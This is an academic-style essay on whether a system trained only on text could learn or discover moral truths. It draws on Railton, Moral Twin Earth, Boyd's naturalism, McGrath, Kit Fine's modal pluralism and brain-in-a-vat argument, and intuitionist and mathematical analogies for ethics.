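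In their first weeks, babies begin to separate speech from other noise and to form expectations about which sounds follow which, so an unusual sequence surprises them. By nine months they can infer someone's goal from their actions, and by twelve to sixteen months they can relate means to goals and follow another person's attention. Railton explains this progress by babies' need to predict their surroundings. Adults are the most important part of those surroundings, and they are hard to predict without representing what they want and believe. Knowing how adults treat one another also helps, because it shows the child whom to trust and imitate. By the age of three or four, children will question a rule from someone in authority if they think it is unfair or causes inappropriate harm. On this account, sensitivity to harm and unfairness can develop from general learning about people, without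 anyone having to install moral principles.

Railton thinks an artificial system could develop the same sensitivity without having feelings. Empathy helps people understand one another, but a system could model people's inner states from their behaviour, and give their goals weight in its decisions, without experiencing those states itself. He points out that governments and corporations make commitments and hold themselves to norms even though they have no unified consciousness. He observes that language systems pick up grammatical and semantic structure from large bodies of text without anyone programming the rules, and asks whether similar learning could extract ethically relevant structure "from the context of human interaction".

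A text-only system encounters only accounts of human interaction. It still learns rather like the infant, since both predict what comes next and adjust when they are wrong, but the system's predictions are tested only against text. Suppose everyone in a town falsely believes that a crying baby calms down sooner if nobody picks it up. A toddler with a baby brother may notice the mistake. A model that has read only the town's letters and manuals will correctly predict that a passage about a baby left to cry goes on to say that the baby calmed down.

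In the Future of Life Institute interview *Peter Railton on Moral Learning and Metaethics in AI Systems* (2020), Railton says that an ethical machine must be able to criticise and correct prevailing moral opinion, not merely learn it, because average opinion has changed greatly over two or three centuries, partly for the better. He thinks the machine's designers needn't find the one true moral theory first, just as the designers of a robot that learns about its surroundings needn't first settle every dispute about the nature of evidence. Text gives a system plenty of material on moral criticism, because people who attacked the morals of their day usually did so in writing. But the system lacks the toddler's way of finding out that the critics and the people they criticised were all mistaken about a fact.

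### Moral Twin Earth

Horgan and Timmons argued in *Troubles on Moral Twin Earth* (1992) and related papers that "good" does not get its reference the way "water" does. Väyrynen sets out their argument in *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* before replying to it.

Imagine a planet, Twin Earth, whose inhabitants use "good" and "right" much as people on Earth do. They use these words to evaluate actions and institutions and to reason about well-being. They usually do what they judge to be right, and they treat such judgments as especially important when deciding what to do. A visitor from Earth would readily translate the words as moral terms. But people on the two planets apply them to different acts. Suppose, for simplicity, that Earthlings call an act good when it maximises overall happiness, while Twin Earthlings call it good when they could will that everyone act on the same principle.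 Suppose also that each property causally regulates the use of "good" on its planet.

The causal theory then implies that "good" refers to one property on Earth and to another on Moral Twin Earth. So if an Earthling says that killing one innocent person to save many is good, and a Twin Earthling says that it is not, they don't really disagree. Horgan and Timmons think this is clearly wrong, because the two seem to be giving different answers to the same question. In the original Twin Earth case, by contrast, if an Earthling called the liquid in a glass "water" and a visitor from Twin Earth said that it wasn't, they could settle the matter by noticing that they were using one word for two liquids. Horgan and Timmons conclude that causal regulation does not fix what "good" refers to, and that any naturalism that depends on it faces a serious problem.

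Some naturalists accept the unwelcome result that the two speakers do not really disagree, as critics described in *Biting the Bullet on Moral Twin Earth* (2014) advise realists to do. This would not make morality a matter of opinion, because both speakers could be stating objective truths about different properties. As *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) points out, people's minds would determine only which property their word picks out, and that is true of every word. But the response runs into trouble when people from the two planets have to act together. If they share a hospital, they need to decide whether to kill the innocent patient, and learning that the killing is good in one sense and not in the other doesn't help them decide.

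Denying the disagreement may not be enough, because Sinhababu's *One-Person Moral Twin Earth Cases* gives examples that need only one person. In each, the person keeps a moral belief despite recognising an actual or possible mismatch with the facts that supposedly determine what the belief is about.

Väyrynen replies that the objection leaves out part of Boyd's theory, on which "good" refers to a property only if the causal mechanisms tend to bring people's beliefs about it closer to the truth. So we have to ask what would happen if people on both planets kept reasoning, free from bias and self-interest. If their views converged, it would very probably be because a single property had regulated both groups' use of "good" from the start. Boyd could then agree with Horgan and Timmons that the Earthling and the Twin Earthling disagree.

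If the two planets' views never converged, people on at least one of them would be failing to approach the truth about moral goodness. Väyrynen argues that the planets must then differ in some other way. Perhaps "good" plays a different practical role on one of them, or the people on one began with beliefs too far from the truth or reason by a less reliable method. Any of these differences, he says, would make it unclear that the two words refer to the same thing, and the objection depends on this being clear.

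The reply works well for convergence but less well for permanent divergence. If two peoples argued forever about whether to kill an innocent man, readers might still feel that they were arguing about the same thing, even after learning that one side's methods were unreliable. Väyrynen also leaves open whether Boyd's extra condition on reference is correct. The exchange does show that we cannot tell whether two communities mean the same thing by "good" just from how they use the word now, because much depends on where their reasoning would lead.

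### A word regulated only by text

If Boyd is right, goodness regulates what people write about it, and what people write regulates a text-only system's use of "good". The system's "good" would then refer to goodness if people's "good" does, much as Luke's "Peano" refers to Peano.

The system would also inherit other people's mistakes. Boyd discusses the divine right of kings, a doctrine that reflected the interests of kings and aristocrats rather than those of their subjects. He argues that it could serve those interests only because people used the language of rights, in other contexts, to talk about real human needs. A subject of such a king might notice that the supposed right benefited only the king and those close to him. A system that had learned the word "right" from the royal court's archives would refer to rights but be wrong about most of them.

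Moral Twin Earth suggests a different test, which is whether the word "good" guides what a system does. Visitors translate the Twin Earthlings' "good" as a moral word because the Twin Earthlings choose by it and resent people who ignore it. A base model uses "good" to continue texts about other people's choices and resentments. On Horgan and Timmons's side of the argument, then, the system's causal history matters less than whether the word guides its actions. Post-training might give the word that role, if a system comes to refuse requests because it classifies them as wrong. Boyd does not require such guidance, since he allows that a nonhuman "cognizing system" could understand the facts about goodness and be entirely indifferent to them.

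One could imagine training one model on Earth's library and another on Moral Twin Earth's, but real training sets contain both, since they include writing by utilitarians, who want to maximise happiness, and by Kantians, who want principles that everyone could act on. Boyd would not expect this to cause much confusion about ordinary cases. He thinks the major moral theories agree about almost all of them, because in real life the goods each theory emphasises tend to occur together. A model's answers should be least stable on the contrived cases in philosophy papers, where Boyd often doubts that there is a right answer.

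A system that has read everything could try to learn what goodness is by finding the property that best explains how its training data uses "good". Boyd's own example suggests why this is risky. In the royal archives, the property that best explains the use of "right" may be usefulness to the king, and to dismiss this as a distortion, the system must already have some idea of what rights are for. Hambly and Yeo (2025) raise a related problem in *Against metasemantics-first moral epistemology*, where they argue that at least one kind of argument from a theory of moral reference to an ethical conclusion fails to pass on justification from its premises.

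In *The Normative Property Dualism Argument*, Hambly draws a related consequence from naturalism like Boyd's. If moral concepts have no definition in non-moral terms, then nobody can deduce the moral truths just by understanding those concepts, even from a complete description of the non-moral facts. Adding a complete list of everyone's moral beliefs would not make the deduction possible. A system learning from text could infer that widely shared and well-tested beliefs are probably true, but this further inference requires a reason to trust the believers.

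### How people gain and lose moral knowledge

Sarah McGrath defends a comparison between moral and empirical knowledge that does not depend on any theory of reference. The working hypothesis of her book *Moral Knowledge* (2019) is that people can acquire and lose moral knowledge in any of the ways they acquire and lose ordinary empirical knowledge. On this hypothesis, any source of empirical knowledge is potentially a source of moral knowledge, and anything that can prevent someone from gaining or keeping empirical knowledge can also prevent them from gaining or keeping moral knowledge.

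McGrath's claim about sources favours the text-only system. People get most of their geography from what others say and write, so if McGrath is right, they could get some of their ethics that way too. The claim about obstacles is less encouraging. Someone who knows that the last bus leaves at ten can lose this knowledge if three apparently honest neighbours insist that it leaves at nine. Similarly, someone who knows that a local custom is cruel might lose that knowledge when everyone around her confidently denies it. She can at least watch the custom again, but a system whose training data is flooded with propaganda for the custom can check the propaganda only against other texts.

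One objection to treating ethics as empirical is that some moral truths seem to need no investigation. Howard and Laskowski's example is that rightness is not a yellow rose. If "rightness" worked like the name "Bill", nobody could be sure of this without checking, because for all anyone knows Bill might be a yellow rose. Howard and Laskowski find it so obvious that people can know this a priori that they reject any theory that denies it. A naturalist could respond by tying the word to a description, such as "the kind of action that a maximally informed observer would desire to perform". Anyone who understood the description would know that no rose fits it. Howard and Laskowski think this response creates other problems for naturalism.

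The objection is aimed at a form of naturalism that reduces moral properties to natural ones. McGrath's hypothesis that every source of empirical knowledge can yield moral knowledge survives it, because the hypothesis allows for other sources. But the objection does show that the comparison with water has limits, and those limits help the case for a text-only system. If competence with a moral word brings some moral knowledge with it, a system that acquired the competence from text would have that knowledge without having observed anything.

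### Discovering a truth and being told it

If ethical knowledge is empirical, someone must have experience of the world to discover a moral truth, but people who learn it later may not need that experience themselves. Somebody had to experiment before anyone could know that water is H2O, but a schoolgirl who reads it in a textbook knows it too, without repeating the experiments. Later knowers need a reliable connection with a discoverer who had access to the evidence. A text-only system's lack of experience therefore doesn't by itself show that it cannot know any moral truths.

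The comparison with natural kinds casts much more doubt on a text-only system's ability to discover moral truths than on its ability to learn them from others. Ruling out learning as well would require a further claim, that moral knowledge, unlike chemical knowledge, cannot be passed on through testimony. Some philosophers do have doubts about moral testimony, but the comparison with chemistry doesn't support them, since people can learn chemistry from books, and the more ethics resembles chemistry, the more plausible it is that ethics can be learned that way too.

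Books are a worse source of ethics than of chemistry partly because no profession has sorted ethical discoveries from errors. Almost every text that mentions the composition of water gives the same formula, and a reader who found two formulas would know to ask a chemist. In *Good on Twin Earth*, Sayre-McCord argues that moral terms differ from natural-kind terms in that people don't defer to scientists about what "good" or "just" really refers to, and don't think they should. They change their minds about what is good when their moral theory changes. A system that learns only from text therefore receives both the discoveries and the errors, without labels to distinguish them.

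A system trained only on text can assess some conflicting moral claims itself. Suppose half the medical books in its training data recommend lying to dying patients, on the ground that patients don't want to know, and the other half condemn it. The system may also have read thousands of letters and diaries by patients, many of whom say they did want to know. It can infer from this testimony that what patients wanted counts against the first group of books, without relying on anyone else's moral verdict.

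A system that learns only from text might even make ethical discoveries. Most of Boyd's moral experiments are episodes in history, which historians study through documents. A system trained on the records of a hundred societies could detect an effect of some institution on people's lives that no single author had noticed. It also doesn't depend entirely on what authors state outright. Boyd says that scientists can almost never spell out everything that guides their intuitive judgments, and the same is presumably true of wise people judging hard cases. But a system trained on enough of their judgments may learn the pattern behind them, just as language models learn rules of grammar that few writers could state.

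Historians interpret documents with the help of a lifetime of dealing with people, which the system lacks. Boyd thinks most people judge how well others are doing partly by sympathy, which includes imagining themselves in the others' place. He allows that a different kind of mind could use a powerful theory of human psychology instead. A text-only system would have to build that theory from the same documents it had to interpret. If the documents were misleading about what people need, the theory would probably be misleading in the same way.

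### What a text-only system could not check

Errors of this kind are hardest to correct when they affect who leaves a written record. Suppose a doctor lies to a dying man about his scan. The man dies without complaining. His daughter, who never learns of the scan, writes to thank the hospital because he was cheerful to the end, and the doctor publishes a paper on the benefits of tact. A system that read the records of thousands of similar cases would have excellent evidence that the lie does no harm. It might suspect a bias, since the dead patients' accounts are missing, but it still couldn't tell how many of them had guessed the truth and spent their last weeks pretending for their families' sake. A night nurse could have found out by asking them while they were alive.

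A system that could exchange messages with patients could also ask, and its input would still be text. In this example, the system is limited because it has to rely on what people have already chosen to record. Asking would remove much of that limitation, but the system would have only the man's typed answer, while the nurse could also see his face.

If Boyd is right that people had to live in the first democracies before they could fully understand what was wrong with slavery, then no amount of reading beforehand would have been enough, because some of the evidence didn't exist yet. A system trained on everything written before those democracies could have found arguments against slavery in the texts, perhaps better ones than the writers had found, but it would still have lacked the results of a social experiment that nobody had tried. People living at the time lacked those results too,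 but they could get them by trying democracy.

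## What does Kit Fine's argument about ethics and necessity show?

Kit Fine, an English philosopher best known for his work in metaphysics and logic, thinks it is a mistake to compare goodness to water. If the comparison held, somebody would have to examine the world to find out what goodness is. Fine argues against it in a paper about necessity, using the example of a brain whose perceptions are nearly all illusions.

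### The brain in the vat

The brain floats in a tank while a computer feeds it the signals that a body would normally send. It seems to see rivers and talk to friends, but there are no rivers and no friends. Fine (2005), in *The Varieties of Necessity*, considers how well such a brain could do in science and in ethics. His argument has four steps:

1. If people learned that most of their perceptions were illusions, they would have little knowledge of natural kinds left.
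2. If people understood ethical terms as they understand scientific terms, a brain in a vat would be as badly placed to acquire moral wisdom as it is to acquire scientific knowledge.
3. It isn't as badly placed.
4. So people don't understand ethical terms in that way.

Fine concludes that the continuity between moral and scientific inquiry stressed by Boyd and Railton "appears entirely misplaced". He thinks mathematical terms are a much better comparison, because it is far less plausible that they depend on a connection with the real world. He was not writing about language models, so using his argument to defend a text-only system extends it.

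Fine assumes step 3, which says that someone can acquire moral wisdom without accurate perception, so anyone who cites him to prove this is citing an assumption. His own view of method suggests caution about assuming it. In *The Question of Realism*, Fine says that we can't count it in favour of an account of mathematics that it allows mathematical beliefs to be known a priori until we have decided whether they can be. The same should hold for ethics.

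Suppose the brain lives through a simulation of the doctor's lie and concludes that the doctor did wrong. There was no doctor, so the brain has learned nothing about what any real doctor did. But it has also come to believe that it is wrong to deceive a competent adult about something that is his to decide, and this belief seems as well supported as it would be if the brain had been thinking about a character in a novel. People often test moral principles on invented cases. Step 3 is therefore plausible for principles, though not for verdicts on particular acts.

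Boyd could accept this and reject step 2. He counts introspection as a kind of observation, and the brain really feels pain when the simulation burns its hand. It also knows what loneliness is like. So it has evidence about what at least one human being needs, but no comparable evidence about water. A naturalist can say that this is why the brain keeps more of its ethics than of its chemistry.

A better test would mislead the brain about human needs too. In a simulation where everyone else flourishes after being humiliated in public, the brain would conclude that humiliating people is good. Boyd would say that the brain is wrong about goodness because it has bad evidence about people. Fine could reply that it knows that helping people flourish is good, and is wrong only about what helps them. Both descriptions fit the case, so the thought experiment doesn't settle their disagreement over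 whether facts about human needs are part of what goodness is or only facts to which moral principles apply.

Even if Fine is right about the brain, a text-only system is in a different position. The brain has a lifetime of experience, most of it misleading about the outside world. The system has no experience, but many of its texts are accurate reports by people who perceived the world. It is better placed than the brain to learn chemistry, since real chemists wrote its textbooks. In ethics, the brain has the advantage of having suffered and wanted things. If the brain can acquire moral wisdom, then moral wisdom doesn't require accurate perception, but it may still require experience of some kind, which the system lacks.

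### Three kinds of "must"

*The Varieties of (Relative) Modality* (Leech, 2015) quotes Fine's thesis that necessity comes in three main forms, which he calls metaphysical, natural and normative, and that none of them can be explained in terms of another. For example, a triangle must have three sides (metaphysical), a dropped cup must fall (natural), and a borrower must return what she borrowed (normative). Each form has its own source, and the blog post *Fine's Harmless Modal Pluralism* quotes Fine's list of these sources: "the identity of things, the natural order, and the normative order".

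A metaphysically necessary truth holds because of what the things involved are. According to Leech, Fine treats logical, conceptual and mathematical necessity as restricted forms of metaphysical necessity. A conceptual necessity, for example, holds because of the nature of concepts in particular. On this view, seven must be prime because of what the number seven is.

Natural necessity is the kind of necessity that laws of nature have, such as the law that force equals mass times acceleration. Fine imagines a world whose objects have "schmass", a property that nothing in our world has. Such a world isn't naturally possible, but nothing about the identity of things seems to rule it out. Normative necessity is the kind that basic moral principles have. If torturing people for fun must be wrong, Fine holds that this isn't because of what torture and wrongness are or because of any law of nature.

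Fine therefore puts mathematics and ethics under different kinds of necessity, even though he recommends mathematics as the better comparison for ethical terms. The comparison is about how people understand the terms, and does not imply that moral principles hold for the same sort of reason as theorems.

Some philosophers would rather define the various necessities in terms of logic. On this approach, a claim *p* is naturally necessary if it follows logically from the laws of nature, *L*. In symbols, □(*L* → *p*), where □ means "it is logically necessary that". Putting a moral code in place of *L* gives a definition of moral necessity. Fine objects that this approach counts too many things as necessary, since every truth follows from itself and so is necessary relative to something. Leech illustrates the worry with "Argos necessity", the necessity of whatever follows from the truths about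 items in the catalogue of Argos, a British retailer. She replies that the laws of nature are more important than the contents of a catalogue, and that natural necessity gets its importance from them.

This reply works less well for ethics. The duellist's code implies that a gentleman must accept a challenge, and a system that had read enough about duelling could derive this as well as any duellist. But the derivation gives nobody a reason to think that a gentleman really must fight. Even if the relevant code is defined as the set of true moral principles, neither logic nor that definition identifies those principles.

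*Fine's Harmless Modal Pluralism* separates several claims in Fine's conclusion and takes his real point to be that a different thing explains each of the three kinds of necessity. The post says it is hard to imagine anyone rejecting this, because if a single thing explained all three kinds, they would coincide. But a naturalist about ethics can reject it by accepting two sources of necessity, rather than one or three. If goodness just is some natural property, basic moral truths hold because of what goodness is, as water must be H2O because of what water is, so no separate normative order is needed to explain them.

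### Could the same lie have been innocent?

Two hypothetical hospitals are alike in every detail. In each, a doctor tells the same lie, from the same motive, to a man with the same illness and the same wish to know. It seems impossible that the lie could be wrong in one hospital and innocent in the other. Philosophers express this by saying that the moral supervenes on the natural. Supervenience means, at its core, that things cannot differ in one respect without differing in some other (Väyrynen 2016). In this debate, "natural" facts include psychological ones, such as what the doctor intended.

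Zangwill (2018), in *Brutalist Non-naturalism and Hume's Principle*, states the principle more exactly. If something has a moral property, it also has some natural property such that anything with that natural property must have the moral property too. For wrongness, *W*, and a natural property, *N*, this becomes:

□∀*x*(*Wx* → ∃*N*(*Nx* ∧ □∀*y*(*Ny* → *Wy*)))

Here □ means "it must be that", and the dispute is over which kind of "must" this is.

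Most philosophers take this necessity to be metaphysical, and naturalists can then explain it easily. If wrongness is itself a natural property, and two acts share all their natural properties, then either both are wrong or neither is. Non-naturalists have more trouble, because they think moral and natural properties are fundamentally different and yet have to explain why acts with the same natural properties always have the same moral properties. According to *Supervenience and the Autonomy of Essence* (2024), it is unclear how they can do this without either giving up that difference or positing mysterious connections.

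Fine argues that the moral supervenes on the natural only with normative necessity. It is then metaphysically possible, though normatively impossible, for a lie to be innocent even if it has all the same natural features as a wrongful one. On his view, there is no metaphysical bond between deception and wrongness, so non-naturalists don't have to find one.

Gideon Rosen defends this solution in *What is normative necessity?* (2020). He argues against metaphysical supervenience from two main premises, non-naturalism and Fine's account of metaphysical necessity. Roughly, if non-naturalism is true, a full account of what wrongness is won't include the natural features that make acts wrong. And a full account of what deception is won't include wrongness. So neither the nature of wrongness nor the nature of deception explains the connection between them, and on Fine's account, that means the connection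 isn't metaphysically necessary.

Stephanie Leary defends non-naturalism in a different way, partly using Fine's and Rosen's own work on essence. A defence of this kind could say, for example, that being bad is part of what pain is, which would make the connection between pain and badness metaphysically necessary after all. Whether this is still non-naturalism depends on whether badness can be part of what a property is while moral facts remain as separate from natural ones as non-naturalists want.

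Rosen also defines a claim as normatively necessary if and only if it would have been true no matter how the non-normative facts had been. The verdict on the doctor is not normatively necessary, because the lie might not have been wrong if the man had asked beforehand never to hear bad news. To be normatively necessary, the principle about deceiving competent adults would have to hold even in a world without doctors, or in one where everybody approved of such lies. Rosen argues that the basic principles of ethics, as non-naturalists understand them, are normatively necessary.

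The definition also helps explain why the two hospitals can't differ. If the same principles hold however the natural facts vary, and those principles determine which natural features make an act wrong, they will give the same result for both lies. Many people will still feel that there is no sense in which torturing someone for fun could have been innocent. Rosen can reply that moral thinking never relies on a claim that strong. When people ask what would be right in other circumstances, they change the circumstances and keep the principles fixed.

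Zangwill thinks non-naturalists need not give up metaphysical supervenience. In his view, moral properties are by nature necessarily connected with natural ones, and asking why is like asking why the fundamental laws of physics are as they are. He traces the contrary feeling to a principle associated with Hume, that there are no necessary connections between distinct things, which he thinks is plainly false. For example, if the members of a set exist, the set must exist too, although a set of people is not a person. Similarly, the number 4 must lie between 3 and 5, although they are three different numbers.

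These examples refute the principle in its general form, but they do less to make the moral case seem unmysterious, because sets and numbers are abstract and a doctor's lie is not. Zangwill replies that if numbers can be a special case, moral properties can be one too. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how many unexplained necessities a theory can have before they count against it.

If breaking a promise is wrong in itself, Zangwill explains why it is *necessarily* wrong by combining the general principle of supervenience with the plain fact that it is wrong. On his account, the nature of moral properties guarantees that some natural features make acts wrong, but not which ones. So someone could know everything Zangwill says about that nature and still not know whether the doctor did wrong.

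Fine divides up grounds much as he divides up necessity. Akhlaghi explains in *Does the Unity of Grounding Matter?* that Fine separates metaphysical, normative and natural grounding, so he would call the deception a normative ground of the lie's wrongness. Selim Berker argues that there is only one grounding relation, because the logical principles that govern it also hold when examples of different kinds are combined. For example, the man was deceived because he believed the doctor, and the lie was wrong because it deceived him, so it was wrong partly because he believed the doctor. Akhlaghi points out that this could matter for non-naturalism, since Ralf Bader argues that its plausibility depends on there being more than one grounding relation. If Bader and Berker are both right, non-naturalism is in serious trouble.

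### From necessity to knowledge

The dispute over supervenience is about why moral truths hold, and Zangwill warns against confusing this with how anyone knows them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kit Fine* says Fine has written little directly on epistemology, and reports his quip, "Metaphysics first, epistemology last".

His view about supervenience does have a strange consequence for learning from text. If he is right, there is a metaphysically possible world that matches ours in every natural respect but has different moral principles. Suppose lying to the dying is not wrong there. What people write is a natural fact, so that world contains exactly the same books as ours. A system trained on them would be identical to one trained here, and would mistakenly condemn the doctor with the same confidence.

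If the possibility of such a world deprives a text-only system of moral knowledge, it deprives people of it too, because the people in that world see, feel and think exactly what people here do, and they also condemn the doctor. A common response to such sceptical possibilities is that knowledge only requires avoiding errors that could easily have happened. On Rosen's definition, no change in the natural facts, however large, would have made the basic principles different, so perhaps this error could not easily have happened. Whether or not this response works, Fine's view gives no reason to think that a text-only system is worse placed than people to know basic principles. It also doesn't explain how people came to believe the right ones.

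Fine's rejection of the comparison with water does not by itself provide that explanation. Even if no empirical discovery could reveal what goodness is, concluding that reasoning can requires assuming that people can find out what goodness is and that reasoning is the only other way to do it.

Mathematics itself gives a reason to doubt that there must be some way to find out. The continuum hypothesis says that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. No experiment could test this, and Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that the standard axioms of set theory, if they are consistent, neither prove nor refute it. Mathematicians disagree about whether there is an answer to find. Some moral questions could likewise be beyond both observation and proof.

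Reasoning is also probably not the only alternative to empirical discovery. Perhaps people recognise that cruelty is wrong partly by recoiling from it. The brain in the vat can recoil from simulated cruelty, so Fine's example supports this view as much as the view that people learn ethics by reasoning. A text-only system would do badly if ethics depended on recoiling, though it would do well if ethics depended on reasoning. Sayre-McCord offers a further alternative, that people look to moral theory and not to science to correct their use of moral terms. In *Good on Twin Earth*, he adds that these terms still resemble natural-kind terms because they purport to refer to something and resist definition. One can therefore reject the comparison with water without accepting the one with mathematics.

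Fine's account of metaphysics offers a more promising premise. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks the method of metaphysics is characteristically a priori and its concepts are "transparent", meaning that there is no gap between the concept and what it is about. "Water" is not transparent, since people understood the word for centuries without knowing that water is H2O. If "good" is transparent, nothing about the nature of goodness is hidden from someone who fully understands the word.

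*The Parochialism of Metaethical Naturalism* (2021) gives an argument that lends this some support. If a world whose rivers contain XYZ turned out to be the actual world, "water" would refer to XYZ. If we only imagine that world, "water" still refers to H2O, and the rivers there contain no water. Naturalists who model "good" on "water" have to say, similarly, that what "good" picks out in a world can depend on whether we take that world to be actual or only imagine it. This seems odd, because if a way of treating patients is cruel in a story, finding out that the story is true shouldn't change which property we are condemning. Text can contain descriptions, so if "good" doesn't behave like "water" in this respect, a complete enough description of a case might be all that anyone needs to judge it.

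But transparency gives less ethical knowledge than it seems to. Howard and Laskowski discuss Derek Parfit's claim that anyone competent with normative concepts is in a position to know, from that competence alone, that moral facts could not be reducible to natural ones. If Parfit is right, competence with moral words brings some important knowledge of what goodness is not, but nobody can work out from that knowledge whether the doctor should have told the truth.

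Fine's theory of necessity makes this problem worse. If seven is prime because of what seven is, someone who understands the number well enough may be able to work out that it is prime. On Fine's account, though, the natures of goodness and wrongness don't make basic moral principles true. Someone could understand both perfectly and still have to choose between several metaphysically possible sets of principles. The more independent normative necessity is of metaphysical necessity, the less the comparison with mathematics explains how anyone could know what is right.

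Moral principles might still be knowable a priori, because people can know some truths a priori even though they could have been false. Anyone who thinks "I am here now" is right, although they could have been somewhere else. The way the words "I", "here" and "now" work guarantees that the thought is true, but on Fine's view nothing about the word "wrong" guarantees that it is wrong to deceive the dying. If people can discover that principle by thinking, they have to do more than work out what words mean. A system that had learned from text exactly what "wrong" means would still need to do this further thinking to discover the principle.

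## Is ethical knowledge like mathematical knowledge?

Euclid proved that there are infinitely many primes, essentially as follows. If we multiply together the primes on any finite list and add one, dividing the result by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of one, so the result must have a prime factor that isn't on the list. A reader who follows this proof knows the conclusion as well as Euclid did, without having observed anything. If basic moral principles can be known in the same way, a text-only system that can reason may have all it needs to learn them.

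### Principles that need no proof

The Scottish philosopher W. D. Ross gave the best-known version of the comparison in *The Right and the Good* (1930). He listed a few basic duties, including to keep promises, make up for past wrongs, help others and not harm them. He counted truthfulness as a kind of promise-keeping, because he thought people who enter a conversation implicitly promise not to lie. According to Ross, these principles are self-evident in the way that mathematical axioms are. He meant that a mature person who thinks about them carefully can see that they are true without a proof. They need not be obvious, and a child may fail to see that they are true.

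Each of Ross's duties counts for or against an act without settling whether the act is right overall. The doctor broke the duty to tell the truth, but he also spared the dying man some fear, and Ross thought there was no formula for weighing one duty against another. So although moral principles resemble axioms on this view, a judgment about a particular act, such as the doctor's, is never self-evident, and nobody can deduce it from the principles as Euclid deduced theorems.

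Michael Huemer defends a more recent intuitionism in *Ethical Intuitionism* (2005). He defines an intuition as how a matter seems to someone who thinks about it, before any inference. For example, it seems that enjoyment is better than suffering, and that it is unjust to punish a person for a crime he did not commit. Huemer holds that if something seems true to a person, she has some justification for believing it unless she has a reason for doubt. He applies this rule to perception and memory as well as ethics.

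Whether a text-only system could have justification of this kind depends on what a seeming is. If a seeming is only a tendency to accept a claim without inferring it from other claims, a trained model has many. If it is a conscious experience, a system without consciousness has none, and could agree with every moral sentence in Huemer's book without having the kind of justification he describes for believing any of them.

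### Bridges, levers and equal persons

In *‘Let no-one ignorant of geometry…’*, Franklin (2021) argues at length that ethics is like mathematics. Franklin observes that ethical knowledge, if there is any, seems to come from thinking rather than measurement. Mathematical knowledge does too, so this alone is no reason to deny that ethics is objective.

He uses the bridges of Königsberg to illustrate what thought alone can establish. In the eighteenth century, seven bridges connected the city's two islands and two riverbanks, and residents noticed they could never cross every bridge exactly once in a single walk. Leonhard Euler proved that such a walk was impossible. Walking into an area and out again uses two bridges, so every area except the ones where the walk starts and ends must have an even number of them. In Königsberg, all four areas had an odd number. Someone who has never seen the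 city can check this from the description, yet the result limits what people can do there.

Franklin thinks moral truths also constrain what happens in the world, though in a different way. Nobody could choose to cross all seven bridges exactly once, but if it were impossible to cross them *justly*, people could still choose to cross them.

He also thinks equality plays a similar part in both subjects. Archimedes showed that a weight of two units balances a weight of one unit placed twice as far from the pivot. He imagined patting the weights flat, like clay, until they covered the whole beam evenly. Equal amounts would then lie on each side of the pivot, so the beam would have to balance. The American philosopher John Rawls hoped for a "moral geometry" in the same spirit. He tried to derive principles of justice from what people would agree to if they started as equals and did not know their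 position in society.

But rigorous deductions from equality can lead to very different moralities. Franklin starts from the equal worth of persons, while Peter Singer starts from the equal importance of interests. Singer concludes that an animal's pain deserves as much consideration as an equal human pain, and that it can be permissible to kill a healthy newborn, since it can't yet want to go on living. Franklin rejects these conclusions. The two philosophers disagree about what is equal to what, so checking their deductions more carefully would not settle the dispute.

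### Facts that don't affect anyone

When someone sees a cup on a table, the light it reflects into her eyes causes her to believe it is there. Numbers don't reflect light or cause anything else, so it is hard to see how anyone's beliefs about them come to match the facts. Paul Benacerraf raised this problem in 1973. Hartry Field later restated it as a demand for an explanation. If mathematicians are mostly right about objects that have no effect on them, there should be some reason why, or it would be an enormous coincidence. Non-naturalists about ethics face the same demand if the moral facts they believe in cause nothing.

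Evolution does not easily explain how we know mathematical truths. A man who sees two wolves enter a thicket and one come out, and concludes that the thicket is empty, is less likely to survive and have children. But the danger comes from the remaining wolf, and it would be just as great if the number two did not exist. Ethical knowledge is no easier to explain this way, since parents who felt obliged to care for their children would have left more descendants whether or not the obligation was real. Franklin adds that the evolutionary models that explain altruism also predict nepotism and tribal warfare. He argues that anyone who explains morality wholly by evolution has no basis for calling altruism good and genocide bad.

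Huemer holds that anyone who adequately grasps a concept will have mostly correct intuitions about it. Someone whose intuitions about triangles were mostly wrong would not really have the concept of a triangle. If so, a text-only system that had acquired moral concepts would have mostly correct moral intuitions. But Huemer's claim is hard to reconcile with Fine's view of normative necessity, on which the nature of wrongness does not settle which acts are wrong.

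Moral realists sometimes reply that mathematics faces the same problem, but nobody gives up arithmetic because of it. Justin Clarke-Doane accepts the parallel in *Morality and Mathematics* (2020) but denies that it helps realists in the way they hope. According to Franklin, Clarke-Doane thinks both subjects concern something independent of minds and language. He is also a pluralist, meaning he thinks that most mathematical claims are true of some structures and false of others, and that no single structure settles the matter.

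His model is Euclid's parallel postulate, which says that for any line and any point not on it, exactly one line through the point never meets the first. This is true on a flat plane. On a sphere, where the "lines" are circles like the equator that divide the surface in half, any two lines meet, so the postulate is false. Pluralism makes it much easier to explain why mathematicians are reliable, because if every consistent geometry is true of some space, they can hardly go wrong as long as they avoid contradicting themselves.

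The same defense of ethics would allow that the doctor's lie is wrong in one sense of "wrong" and innocent in another, equally good sense. This would not help the doctor decide what to say, just as it did not help in the hospital shared by Earth and Moral Twin Earth. Clarke-Doane therefore treats practical decisions as the exception to the parallel between ethics and mathematics, because they need a single answer. Realists who appeal to mathematics to defend moral facts about what people should do get less support from it than they hoped for.

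Franklin objects that the parallel postulate isn't a definite claim until someone specifies the space, and that it is simply true of the flat plane. He concedes that set theorists may never settle some disputes, including the one over the continuum hypothesis. But he compares ethics with arithmetic, and Clarke-Doane himself admits that pluralism is less plausible for the whole numbers.

This reply works better for arithmetic than for ethics. Franklin acknowledges that ancient Greek ethics was barely aware of the equality of persons and that slave-owning societies did not recognise it, yet those societies could all add. He also limits his comparison to claims about what has value, such as the claim that an ecosystem is valuable, and accepts that a logical gap separates such claims from decisions. The doctor could agree that honesty and peace of mind are both valuable and still not know what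 to say.

Benacerraf's problem is no worse for a text-only system than for people. If moral facts affect nobody, people don't detect them with their senses either, so the system isn't missing a signal that people receive. But its moral beliefs come mostly from what people wrote, so it is unlikely to be reliable unless something made those people reliable.

### Principles that may need evidence

Other philosophers think the comparison with mathematics fails because even basic moral principles depend on experience. In *A Critique of A Priori Moral Knowledge*, Lane (2018) argues that evidence is needed for some foundational ethical principles, as well as for verdicts such as that drink-driving is wrong, which may depend on accident statistics.

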